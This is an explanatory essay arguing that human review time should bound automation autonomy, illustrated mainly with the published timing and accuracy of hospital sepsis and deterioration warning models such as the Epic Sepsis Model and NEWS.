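# How the time available for human review should limit AI autonomy

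## What human review needs, and how hospital warning systems work

In human review of an automated system, a person checks what the system has produced or is about to do, and can correct or stop it. Hospitals and airlines have depended on such checks for decades, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, defines oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system is running, to reduce risks sufficiently. If the person finishes checking too late for action to help, the system has in practice run without oversight, even if the written procedure requires it. The time available for review and the time review takes should therefore limit how much a system may do before a person approves it.

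Hospitals are a good place to study the problem, because their electronic records contain times for alerts, calls and treatments.

### From alert to treatment

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman of 70 is on a surgical ward three days after a bowel operation. At 02:10 a nursing assistant enters her temperature, pulse and breathing rate into the electronic record, and the hospital's software recalculates her risk of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The new score is above the hospital's threshold, so at 02:12 the software sends an alert to her nurse's phone.

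The nurse helps another patient until 02:20 and looks at the phone at 02:23. She walks to the bed, repeats the measurements, examines the wound and reads the latest blood results, which takes until 02:35. Then she rings the doctor on call. By 02:45 they agree that an infection is likely. The doctor enters the orders, the nurse draws blood for the laboratory and fetches the antibiotic, and the drip starts at 03:10.

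The treatment came 58 minutes after the alert arrived: 8 minutes of waiting, 3 of noticing, 12 of inspecting, 10 of deciding and 25 of acting. This total is the *required review time*, the time a person needs to notice, inspect, decide and act, including any wait while other items are handled. Acting took almost half of that time, and a clearer alert would not have shortened that step.

The *review window* runs from when a machine's output reaches a person to the last moment when that person can still change the outcome. Suppose this patient's window closed at 03:30. The antibiotic then came with 20 minutes to spare. If a second emergency had kept the nurse busy for another half hour, the same careful review would have ended at 03:40, ten minutes too late.

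### The time condition

Write R for the required review time and W for the review window. Human review can work only if

R ≤ W, where R = waiting + noticing + inspecting + deciding + acting.

The time a review takes (R) and the time available for it (W) both vary from case to case. Some infections kill in hours while others progress over days, and reviews can be faster on quiet nights. The useful quantity is therefore F = P(R ≤ W), the share of cases in which the review finishes in time.

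Average times are a poor substitute for F. Suppose that half of reviews take 10 minutes and half take 50, while half of windows last 20 minutes and half last 60. The average review takes 30 minutes and the average window lasts 40, but F depends on how reviews and windows are paired. If long reviews are as likely to have a short window as a long one, a quarter of all reviews finish late and F is 0.75. If long reviews always have short windows, F falls to 0.5, and if they always have long windows, it is 1. It is quite plausible that long reviews and short windows would coincide on a ward, since several patients who get worse quickly on the same night will also keep the staff busy.

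*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that write, defend and test software, sets much the same condition, that the decision window must be longer than the time a competent reviewer needs. Actions that fail this test should be kept within limits that people have set beforehand, not queued for approval. The paper proposes two indicators, the median review time relative to the window and the depth of the queue. Queue depth is useful because waiting can use up the window even when reviewers are working at full speed. The median gives little information about the late cases, which are the ones that matter.

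R is the time that a competent check needs, which may be far more than the time somebody spends. A nurse who dismisses an alert after four seconds has not reviewed it. This is one way that *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make an oversight arrangement look faster than it is. Guarding against the bias also takes time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, and this step makes each review longer.

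W is also difficult to set for sepsis, because the benefit of antibiotics shrinks as the delay grows, with no particular minute at which they stop working. Anyone who calculates F for sepsis has to choose a deadline, and the value of F depends on that choice.

Researchers who evaluate medical models usually measure *lead time*, which is how long before an event, or before clinicians recognise it, a model raises its alert. Lead time is related to the review window but different from it. If the event is a cardiac arrest, the review window is shorter than the lead time, because the alert has to reach somebody and the treatment has to take effect before the heart stops. If the event is the onset of sepsis, the window can be longer than the lead time, because treatment still helps after onset. When doctors have already recognised the illness and started treatment, an alert may give them nothing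 new to do, even if it comes hours before some later event.

### Warning systems on a ward

The simplest tools are early warning scores. In the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the Royal College of Physicians in London introduced in 2012, a nurse gives points for breathing rate, blood oxygen, use of extra oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. The further a reading is from normal, the more points it gets. A total of 5 calls for an urgent review, and 7 for an emergency one. Anyone with the chart can redo the sum in a minute and see which reading raised it.

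Software companies also build proprietary scores into the record systems they sell to hospitals. The best known is the sepsis model from the American company Epic. Such models can use laboratory results, diagnoses and drug orders as well as vital signs, and they recalculate the risk automatically. The nurse often cannot tell why the score rose, so the inspecting stage depends more on going to see the patient.

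Bedside monitors work on a shorter timescale. They measure heart rhythm, oxygen or blood pressure continuously and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. When a patient's heart has stopped pumping, the review window is a few minutes at most, but many alarms concern much less serious events. An *actionable alarm* is a correct alarm for a condition that calls for intervention or consultation. An alarm can be correct without being actionable, for example when a patient's pulse exceeds the limit for ten seconds while they turn over in bed.

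An alert on a general ward often leads staff to call a *rapid response team*, a group of hospital staff with critical care skills who come to ward patients whose condition is worsening. Sundararajan, Flabouris and Thompson (2016), in *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems*, explain that hospitals created these teams because documented abnormalities in vital signs often precede deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned admissions to intensive care. A physician leads some teams, which are usually called medical emergency teams, and a nurse practitioner leads others. Ward staff should call the team when a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate or neurological state meets a set criterion, or when a staff member is worried.

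Physicians divide the arrangement into an afferent limb, which covers detecting deterioration and calling the team, and an efferent limb, which covers the team's assessment and treatment. Sepsis models, early warning scores and monitors all serve the afferent limb. *Failure to escalate* means not calling the team, or calling it late, when the patient meets the calling criteria; the term in the medical literature is "afferent limb failure". Sundararajan and colleagues identify three stages at which it occurs: staff may not detect the abnormal reading, may not record it, or may record it but not act. Better software can help with detection and recording. A nurse who sees the correct reading but hesitates to wake a senior doctor has a different problem, and that delay also uses up the time available to respond.

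### What the accuracy figures mean

Research on these systems often uses four measures, which an example with ten patients can illustrate. Two of the patients have sepsis, and a model scores them 9 and 4. The other eight score 7, 5, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The hospital sends an alert for every score of 4 or more, so it sends five alerts.

- *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that set off an alert. Both septic patients did, so it is 100%.
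- *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alerts that turn out to be real cases: two of five, or 40%.
- The *number needed to evaluate* is how many alerts staff must check to find one real case. It is 1 divided by the PPV, here 2.5.
- *AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model scores a random real case above a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The patient with a score of 9 outranks all eight non-cases and the patient with a score of 4 outranks five of them. That is 13 of 16 possible pairs, or 0.81.

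If the hospital raises the threshold to 6, only two alerts remain. The PPV rises to 50%, but the system misses one of the two septic patients.

AUROC does not depend on how rare the disease is, so it is a bad guide to workload. If there were ten times as many patients without sepsis, with the same spread of scores, and still only two with it, the AUROC would still be 0.81. But the threshold of 4 would now produce 32 alerts for the same two cases. The PPV would drop to about 6%, and the number needed to evaluate would rise to 16. At five minutes a check, staff would spend 80 minutes for each real case they found, all of which would add to other patients' waiting time. None of the four measures accounts for when alerts arrive either, so a model could reach a high AUROC with alerts that come too late for anyone to use.

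### Levels of autonomy

A sepsis alert leaves every action to people, but other machines do more. Engineers have long described these differences on a ten-level scale that goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Time already limited human control in this work, because some steps needed corrections faster than a picture could reach the operator and a command could travel back. The table paraphrases a simplified version of the scale, which Sheridan published in 1992 and *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reprints.

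| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Carries it out automatically after a limited time for a veto | Stopping it before the time runs out |
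| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Dealing with the result |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if the computer so decides | Dealing with whatever comes to light |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

*Autonomy level* here means how much a machine may do before a person has agreed to it. For review time, the most important boundary is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, called *ask-first*, the machine does nothing until a person approves. At level 6, called a *veto window*, the machine acts after a set time unless a person stops it. If a busy reviewer never opens the message, the machine does nothing under ask-first but acts under a veto window. The *time-out default* is what happens when nobody has answered by the end of the review window. When a reviewer is overloaded, this default determines the outcome of more cases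 than the reviewer does.

The default could be a move to a safe state rather than a plain yes or no. A working group at the seminar that Langer and colleagues report on considered a remote supervisor for a fleet of self-driving cars. The cars pass critical situations to the supervisor but make time-critical decisions themselves. The supervisor can, among other options, put a car into a safe state, though the group left open whether such a state always exists. While a car can often pull over, a patient with sepsis has no comparable safe state.

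A veto window also works only if a stop command takes effect before the harm occurs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore asks operators to test the halt in drills and log how long it takes.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scheme in 2000. They distinguished four kinds of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each can have its own level of automation, which describes hospital software much better than a single number does. A sepsis model gathers and analyses data with almost no human help and may suggest a treatment, but it gives no drugs. Automation can also affect review time well before any action. Inagaki gives the example of an engine fire during take-off. The aircraft's systems may hold back the fire bell until the plane has reached about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after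 it passes the speed at which the pilots are committed to take off. The designers delay the bell so that the review window starts when the crew can use it.

A low autonomy level does not guarantee time to think. When two aircraft are on course to collide, the collision avoidance system tells the pilots to climb or descend. Inagaki places this at level 4, because the system only advises and the pilots fly the manoeuvre, but they are supposed to begin within 5 seconds. They may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong, but 5 seconds gives them little time to become sure. Choosing a level requires both W and R, which have to be determined separately because the levels only describe who acts.

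### What an effective reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. All four take time. The power to intervene is useless if, to take an example from the paper, the override button works only for a split second. Sterz and colleagues also warn that a few seconds may be too short to gain the information, which on a hospital ward means walking to the bed and reading the blood results. They do not list time pressure as a threat to self-control or fitting intentions, and they count a worker who hits the stop button by reflex as self-controlled. Over a whole shift, however, these two conditions also depend on time. Self-control includes keeping one's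 attention on the task, which exhaustion undermines, so a reviewer needs rest as well as minutes per case. Intentions suffer when reviewers lack the time to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may leave a wrong output alone if overriding it means filing a report that they would find hard to justify.

A reviewer can meet all of these conditions in general and still not meet them in a particular case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) accounts for this by distinguishing a person's ability to act from the feasibility of intervening in the current situation. Ability includes skill, authority and willingness. Feasibility covers how often interventions are needed, how much effort and time each one takes, and how urgent it is. Training improves ability but may not make intervention more feasible.

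Reviewers can be short of time even in calm settings. For a workshop on designing review software, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025) gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for two exercises with 41 student answers each. An expert who read all 82 answers would have had less than 15 seconds for each.

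Some machines act too fast for any human to review. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of automatic fuel injector pump control, where engineers define the permitted behaviour in advance and enforce it in the control system. F is zero there, which is acceptable because the engineers can describe every situation the pump will meet. Manheim and Homewood point out that this method depends on such a complete description, and that it fails when the context changes or when the system's scope of action has no firm limits.

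## How much warning sepsis and deterioration models give

Hospital records do not show when a patient's review window closed, so researchers publish lead times instead. Published median lead times for the Epic Sepsis Model, perhaps the most widely used machine-learning model in health care, range from zero to about ten hours. Epic has improved the model since the lowest of these figures, but much of the variation comes from differences between hospitals and in how studies measure lead time.

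### How researchers measure lead time

To calculate lead time, researchers choose an alert threshold and an end point, then measure the time from when a patient's score first reached the threshold to the end point. They usually report the median with the interquartile range (IQR), which spans the middle half of patients.

The end point is hard to choose because nobody can measure exactly when sepsis starts. *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation* (2017), which describes an early machine-learning model for sepsis, gives the example of a patient who became septic in intensive care after heart surgery. The model detected the sepsis 17 hours before the first antibiotics and 36 hours before the patient met a formal definition. Both are correct lead times for the same alert, but the doctors were already treating the patient for the last 19 of those 36 hours, when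 the alert could have given them little new information.

Most recent studies use the Sepsis-3 criteria, an international definition from 2016 that requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score, which grades how badly the organs are failing. In practice, researchers infer a suspected infection from records showing that clinicians took a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and gave antibiotics. Because the definition depends on what clinicians did, a septic patient whom nobody suspected or treated does not count as a case, although an alert might have helped that patient most.

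Even studies that use Sepsis-3 date the onset of sepsis differently. Some use the rise in the SOFA score, others the first culture or antibiotic. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports how lead time varied with the definition when version 2 of the Epic model ran without alerting staff. The study covered 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. The median lead time was 3.4 hours under Sepsis-3, 4.5 hours under the definition that the US government uses to grade hospitals' sepsis care, and 1.4 hours under the one that it uses to track how common sepsis is.

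When lead time is measured to something clinicians do, such as giving the first antibiotic, a long lead time can reflect slow treatment as well as a good model. If a ward gives antibiotics two hours later than it could have, the lead time grows by two hours, even though neither the alert nor the disease has changed.

The usual median lead time also leaves out every patient the model missed. Suppose ten patients become septic and the model flags six of them, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 hours ahead. The median for those six is 4 hours. If the four missed patients count as zero, the median for all ten is 1.5 hours. Sepsis studies normally report the median for flagged patients only. A hospital that wants to know how often its staff will have enough time needs the median for all septic patients, or better still the whole distribution.

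### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It was a logistic regression, a formula that gave each item in the record a fixed weight and turned the sum into a risk score from 0 to 100.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre. The AUROC was 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 septic patients (67%), although it flagged 18% of all hospitalisations. It flagged 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all septic patients. This is the most useful number in the study for judging review time, because an alert could have brought treatment forward only in these cases.

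Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a University of Michigan article about the study, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, using only billing codes. Hospitals assign those codes to a whole stay, so they are a poor guide to the hour sepsis began.

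Later tests elsewhere gave similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 external validations of Epic's prediction tools. For the sepsis model, it pools three studies from 11 sites and finds an AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. Results varied widely between sites. In one network of nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 at a hospital where 12% of patients had sepsis to 0.72 at one where 4% did. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the researchers who studied that network suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

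In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that the review mostly covers first-generation models. That is true for sepsis, since all three pooled studies tested version 1. The review also didn't pool lead times, so it offers no evidence on whether the alerts came early enough.

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, measured the timing of alerts across 145,885 visits in 2023 to two county emergency departments in Houston, Texas, where version 1 of the model was in live use. The model raised an alert for 2,253 patients who had sepsis at some point in their stay. For half of these patients the alert came after the sepsis had begun. The median lead time was 0 minutes, with an 80% interval from 6 hours 42 minutes on one side of onset to 12 hours on the other. Another 3,180 patients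 with sepsis had no alert. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within 6 hours, the PPV was 7.6% and the sensitivity 14.7%.

The Houston alert popped up only when a doctor or nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6, so a score could cross that threshold long before anybody saw the alert. Studies that run a model silently measure lead time from when the score crosses the threshold, so they don't account for this delay.

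A zero median suggests that the alerts may have come after clinicians already suspected sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. It treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a blood lactate test as the sign that somebody already suspected sepsis. In 85% of septic patients, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before, the median culture 46 minutes and the median lactate test 43 minutes.

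They then scored the model three times, each time with an earlier cut-off:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The score was this low partly because the first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics raised the patient's score. Scarce data also contributed. A typical septic patient's record held 22 laboratory and medication orders when clinicians first acted, and 79 by the time the patient met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used no orders, only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past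 visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than the Epic model's.

The AUROC of 0.47 may still understate the model's performance. Kamran and colleagues represented each hospitalisation by its highest score before the cut-off. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within 5 hours, while the median patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and so had many more chances to reach a high score. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, examined this effect with a different model on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. Longer stays tended to produce higher peak scores by chance, and the peak-score AUROC rose when they cut off the records of patients without sepsis at matching times. Moving the cut-off earlier for septic patients can thus lower the AUROC even if the model is no worse.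 The fall in sensitivity does not depend on any comparison with patients without sepsis, though, and the model that Kamran and colleagues tested had flagged one septic patient in five before clinicians acted.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines the output of many decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

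The largest test so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It followed 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at four US health systems from the day each system switched to version 2 of the model. Of these, 7,401 met the Sepsis-3 criteria. The model produced a score every 15 minutes. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's threshold so the model caught 60% of the septic patients. They used the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as the time when clinicians recognised sepsis.

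| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Hours before sepsis criteria, median | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Hours before sepsis criteria, IQR | 2.7–16.7 | 1.3–81.4 | 0.7–6.6 | 0.9–27.4 |
| Hours before clinician recognition, median | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
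| Hours before clinician recognition, IQR | 2.4–15.1 | 0.0–42.6 | 0.6–5.2 | 0.5–13.4 |
| Number needed to evaluate, sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Number needed to evaluate, sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Number needed to evaluate, sepsis at any time in the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Septic patients excluded because of the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

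Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. When the researchers moved the end point forward to when clinicians recognized sepsis, version 2's AUROCs were 0.80 to 0.90, only slightly below the original figures. It did not show the sharp drop in performance that Kamran and colleagues found in version 1.

Dutta and colleagues also found no drop in AUROC under Sepsis-3 when they removed predictions made after the first culture or antibiotic order. But they already date Sepsis-3 onset from the first culture or antibiotic, so the filter had little to remove and the result is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. When they removed predictions made after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

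In the four-system study, the two sites with the best AUROC, Emory and MetroHealth, had two of the three shortest lead times before clinician recognition and the two shortest before patients met the sepsis criteria. Most septic patients at these sites met the criteria while still in the emergency department, typically 4 to 5 hours after arrival. Such patients are easier to distinguish from other patients, but no model can give seven hours' warning about someone who becomes septic four hours after arriving. A hospital that chose a model by AUROC alone would therefore not know how much warning to expect.

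The 10.3-hour figure for Oregon needs some caution. It is longer than the median time from arrival to sepsis there, which is 7.2 hours in the paper's table. That is possible if the patients the model flagged became septic later than the others. But the paper's text gives the same figures, 10.3 hours with an IQR of 1.3 to 81.4, for the time from arrival to sepsis, so one of the two may be a mistake. The discussion also gives two different ranges for lead times across sites, 1.5 to 9.1 hours and 1.9 to 10.2 hours.

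Wong and colleagues conclude that the medians suggest an adequate window to re-examine patients, order tests or start treatment. That is fair for the median flagged patient, but a quarter of flagged patients at Emory had at most 0.6 hours (36 minutes) between the alert and the first order that clinicians placed anyway. A review as long as the 58 minutes in the ward example would have ended after that order. At Oregon, the lower quartile was zero.

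All these lead times describe only the 60% of septic patients whom the model caught. If the missed 40% count as having had no warning, the median for all septic patients in the analysis falls below the lower quartile in the table, to less than 2.7 hours at Michigan and less than 0.7 hours at Emory.

This calculation still leaves out the fastest cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, because the scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who became septic within that hour and had no blood count, who made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of septic patients depending on the site. The model had no reliable prediction for any of them. When they are included, about 42% of septic patients at Michigan and 54% at Emory got an advance alert. About a fifth of Michigan's septic patients had at least 7.3 hours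 of warning, and about a quarter of Emory's had at least 1.9 hours.

The number needed to evaluate depends on the time horizon, which determines which alerts count as correct. An alert ten hours before sepsis counts as false on a 4-hour horizon but correct on a whole-stay one. Staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts for each real case to find patients who will become septic in the next four hours, but only 4 to 8 if they just want a list of patients to watch more closely. Wong and colleagues recommend the whole-stay figure for this second use. A long and uncertain lead time is acceptable for a watch list but not for alerts that demand immediate review.

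The alerts in the study were live, which biases the results in the model's favour. An alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders helped the patient qualify as septic. A large distortion is less likely because the researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, and all four systems had already used alerts from version 1.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

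A model that recalculates a patient's risk every 15 minutes produces 96 scores a day. Researchers can test whether it ever flagged the right patients or whether each score was right when it appeared, and the two tests can give very different results.

In an invented example, a model scores two patients once an hour. Anna has a high score for the three hours before she becomes septic. Ben has a high score for 48 hours because of chronic kidney disease and never becomes septic. Counting by patient gives one true alarm and one false one, a PPV of 50%. Counting by prediction gives 3 correct high scores out of 51, a PPV of about 6%, and this is the PPV that matches the experience of a nurse who receives a message for each high score.

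In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) made both calculations for version 2 of the Epic model, using the same 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. The model ran silently, without local retraining, and they used a threshold of 25, Epic's recommended starting point.

The count by patient used each septic patient's highest score in the 8 hours before onset and every other patient's highest score in the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about 6 false alerts for each true one. The count by prediction used the highest score of the past two hours, updated every hour from the second hour of each stay, and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or about 24 false alerts for each true one.

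Tuttle and colleagues argue that the count by patient is too generous because picking the best score from the 8 hours before onset requires knowing when onset will be, which nobody knows at the time. The count also leaves out false alarms that septic patients set off earlier in their stay. In their data, patients without sepsis stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, since many came to the emergency department and went home, so they had little time to set off a false alarm. Kamran and colleagues looked only at admitted patients at Michigan, whose longer stays gave them more time to set one off. The same scoring method can therefore overstate a model's performance in one hospital and understate it in another.

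The drop at the Boston hospitals is unusually steep. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, and their AUROCs on a 4-hour horizon were still 0.75 to 0.86. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 on an 8-hour horizon. Both groups tested locally retrained models, which probably explains some of the gap. The method of averaging may explain more. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay and then averaged across hours. Pooling all hours instead raises the AUROC of a model that gives higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis occurs (72% of cases at the Boston hospitals began within the first 12 hours). That increase is of little use to a nurse choosing between two patients who arrived together.

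The Boston model flagged 62% of septic patients in advance, with a median lead time of 2 hours (IQR 0.75 to 5). The researchers also simulated muting a patient's alerts for 8 hours after the first, a common remedy for repeated alerts, and the AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to chance. They think that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later become septic, silenced the alerts closer to onset. A patient may then have an alert many hours before onset and none in the hours when it would have been most useful.

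Predictions are also less accurate the earlier they are made. On the Berlin data, Do and colleagues found that every method of scoring gave better results as the prediction horizon shortened. The AUROC was 0.61 for a single prediction 6 hours before onset, compared with 0.67 when they scored every hour up to onset.

### Scores for deterioration in general

Hospitals also use scores that warn of serious decline from any cause. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six of them on 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. NEWS, its successor NEWS2 and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) are simple point scores, while eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index are proprietary computer models. Deterioration meant death on the ward or a transfer from the ward to intensive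 care, which happened to 4.6% of patients.

The researchers set the lower threshold equivalent to a NEWS of 5 and the higher one to a NEWS of 7. They counted any event that the score missed as a lead time of zero, so these medians are stricter than those in the sepsis studies.

| Score | AUROC | Lower threshold: events caught | Lower threshold: median lead time | Higher threshold: events caught | Higher threshold: median lead time | Higher threshold: PPV (event within 24 hours) |
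|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 84% | 22 h | 76% | 11 h | 23.3% |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 82% | 28 h | 65% | 6 h | 15.8% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 84% | 31 h | 67% | 8 h | 19.1% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 71% | 20 h | 47% | 0 h | 16.6% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 82% | 31 h | 54% | 1 h | 14.5% |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 83% | 26 h | 65% | 5 h | 16.9% |

NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, beat two of the three proprietary models on PPV at both thresholds, and at the higher one it also gave more warning. The Rothman Index has a median warning time of zero at the higher threshold because it detected fewer than half of the events, so the median patient was one it had missed. eCART had the best results, but they call for some caution. The company behind it, AgileMD, is among the authors' affiliations, and the researchers calculated eCART and NEWS scores afterwards from stored records,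 whereas the Epic and Rothman scores came from live use. The Epic index did about as well here as elsewhere. Patel and colleagues pooled seven studies of it and found an AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own sites.

The choice of threshold affects lead time far more than most differences between the scores do. With NEWS, lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 increases the median lead time from 8 hours to 31. However, 32% of all patients reach the lower threshold during their stay, compared with 14% for the higher one, and every extra alert takes reviewers' time.

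The 31 hours also overstate the useful warning, because the researchers measured from the first time a patient reached the threshold to the first deterioration. A patient who scored 5 on Monday because of pain, recovered, and went to intensive care with pneumonia on Wednesday would be recorded as having a lead time of about two days, although Monday's alert had nothing to do with the pneumonia. The upper quartile of 81 hours in the Oregon sepsis data may be overstated for the same reason. Very long lead times often mean that the alert identified a generally frail patient, which can justify closer watching but gives a reviewer nothing specific to act on.

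A transfer to intensive care is also a human decision that depends on free beds, so a hospital that is slow to move patients will record longer lead times. Edelson and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the scores identified patients whom staff were not already worried about. The ideal lead time is also unknown and probably depends on what staff have to do. They cite earlier research suggesting that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within 4 to 6 hours of meeting deterioration criteria.

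### When the treatment window closes

To turn a lead time into a review window, a hospital also has to know how long treatment can wait. There is evidence that doctors would want to treat sepsis well before its formal onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written summaries of eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8).

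A median lead time of 1.9 or 4.2 hours before the criteria are met is late by this benchmark. A model that learns to predict Sepsis-3 onset could prompt treatment hours after an attentive doctor would have begun it. The comparison is rough, because it rests on only eight cases and someone reading a case summary for a study has nothing else to attend to. In the Michigan records, the median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before the criteria were met, under a somewhat different definition. The gap between 55 minutes and 7 hours might be time that better warning could recover, or it might only show that sepsis is easier to recognize in a written summary.

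How much those hours matter is disputed. Treatment guidelines recommend starting therapy within an hour of recognising sepsis. Dutta and colleagues say mortality rises 4% with each hour of delay, citing several studies, including the 2017 work by Seymour and colleagues on mandated emergency care. For septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation* cites an estimate by Kumar and colleagues that mortality rises 7.6% with each hour of delay after the pressure drops.

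Both figures are rates at which risk rises with delay, so a hospital has to choose its own deadline. Suppose that a patient treated at once has a 10% risk of death, that the 4% is a relative increase, and that the hospital will accept at most one extra percentage point of risk. The risk reaches 11% after about 2.4 hours. For a patient in shock with a 40% risk and an increase of 7.6% an hour, it rises by one point in about 20 minutes. The hospital can add the tolerated delay to the lead time, because delay adds risk only once the illness has begun. Emory's median lead time of 1.9 hours before the criteria are met, plus 2.4 hours of tolerated delay, would give a review window of a little over 4 hours. A patient who arrives already in shock has no lead time, so the window is about 20 minutes.

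These slopes come from observational records, where delays were not randomly assigned. Patients who wait longer for antibiotics differ from those who get them quickly, for example in having less typical symptoms or being on a busier ward, and statistical adjustment may not remove these differences. The slope may also vary between groups of patients. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* analyzed 34,087 patients, using two models to sort them by their likelihood of having sepsis and of going into shock. About 40% were classed as having only possible sepsis. Very few of these patients developed sepsis, and antibiotic timing made minimal difference to their outcomes. For patients with probable sepsis and a high risk of shock, mortality was high and the best timing remains unclear.

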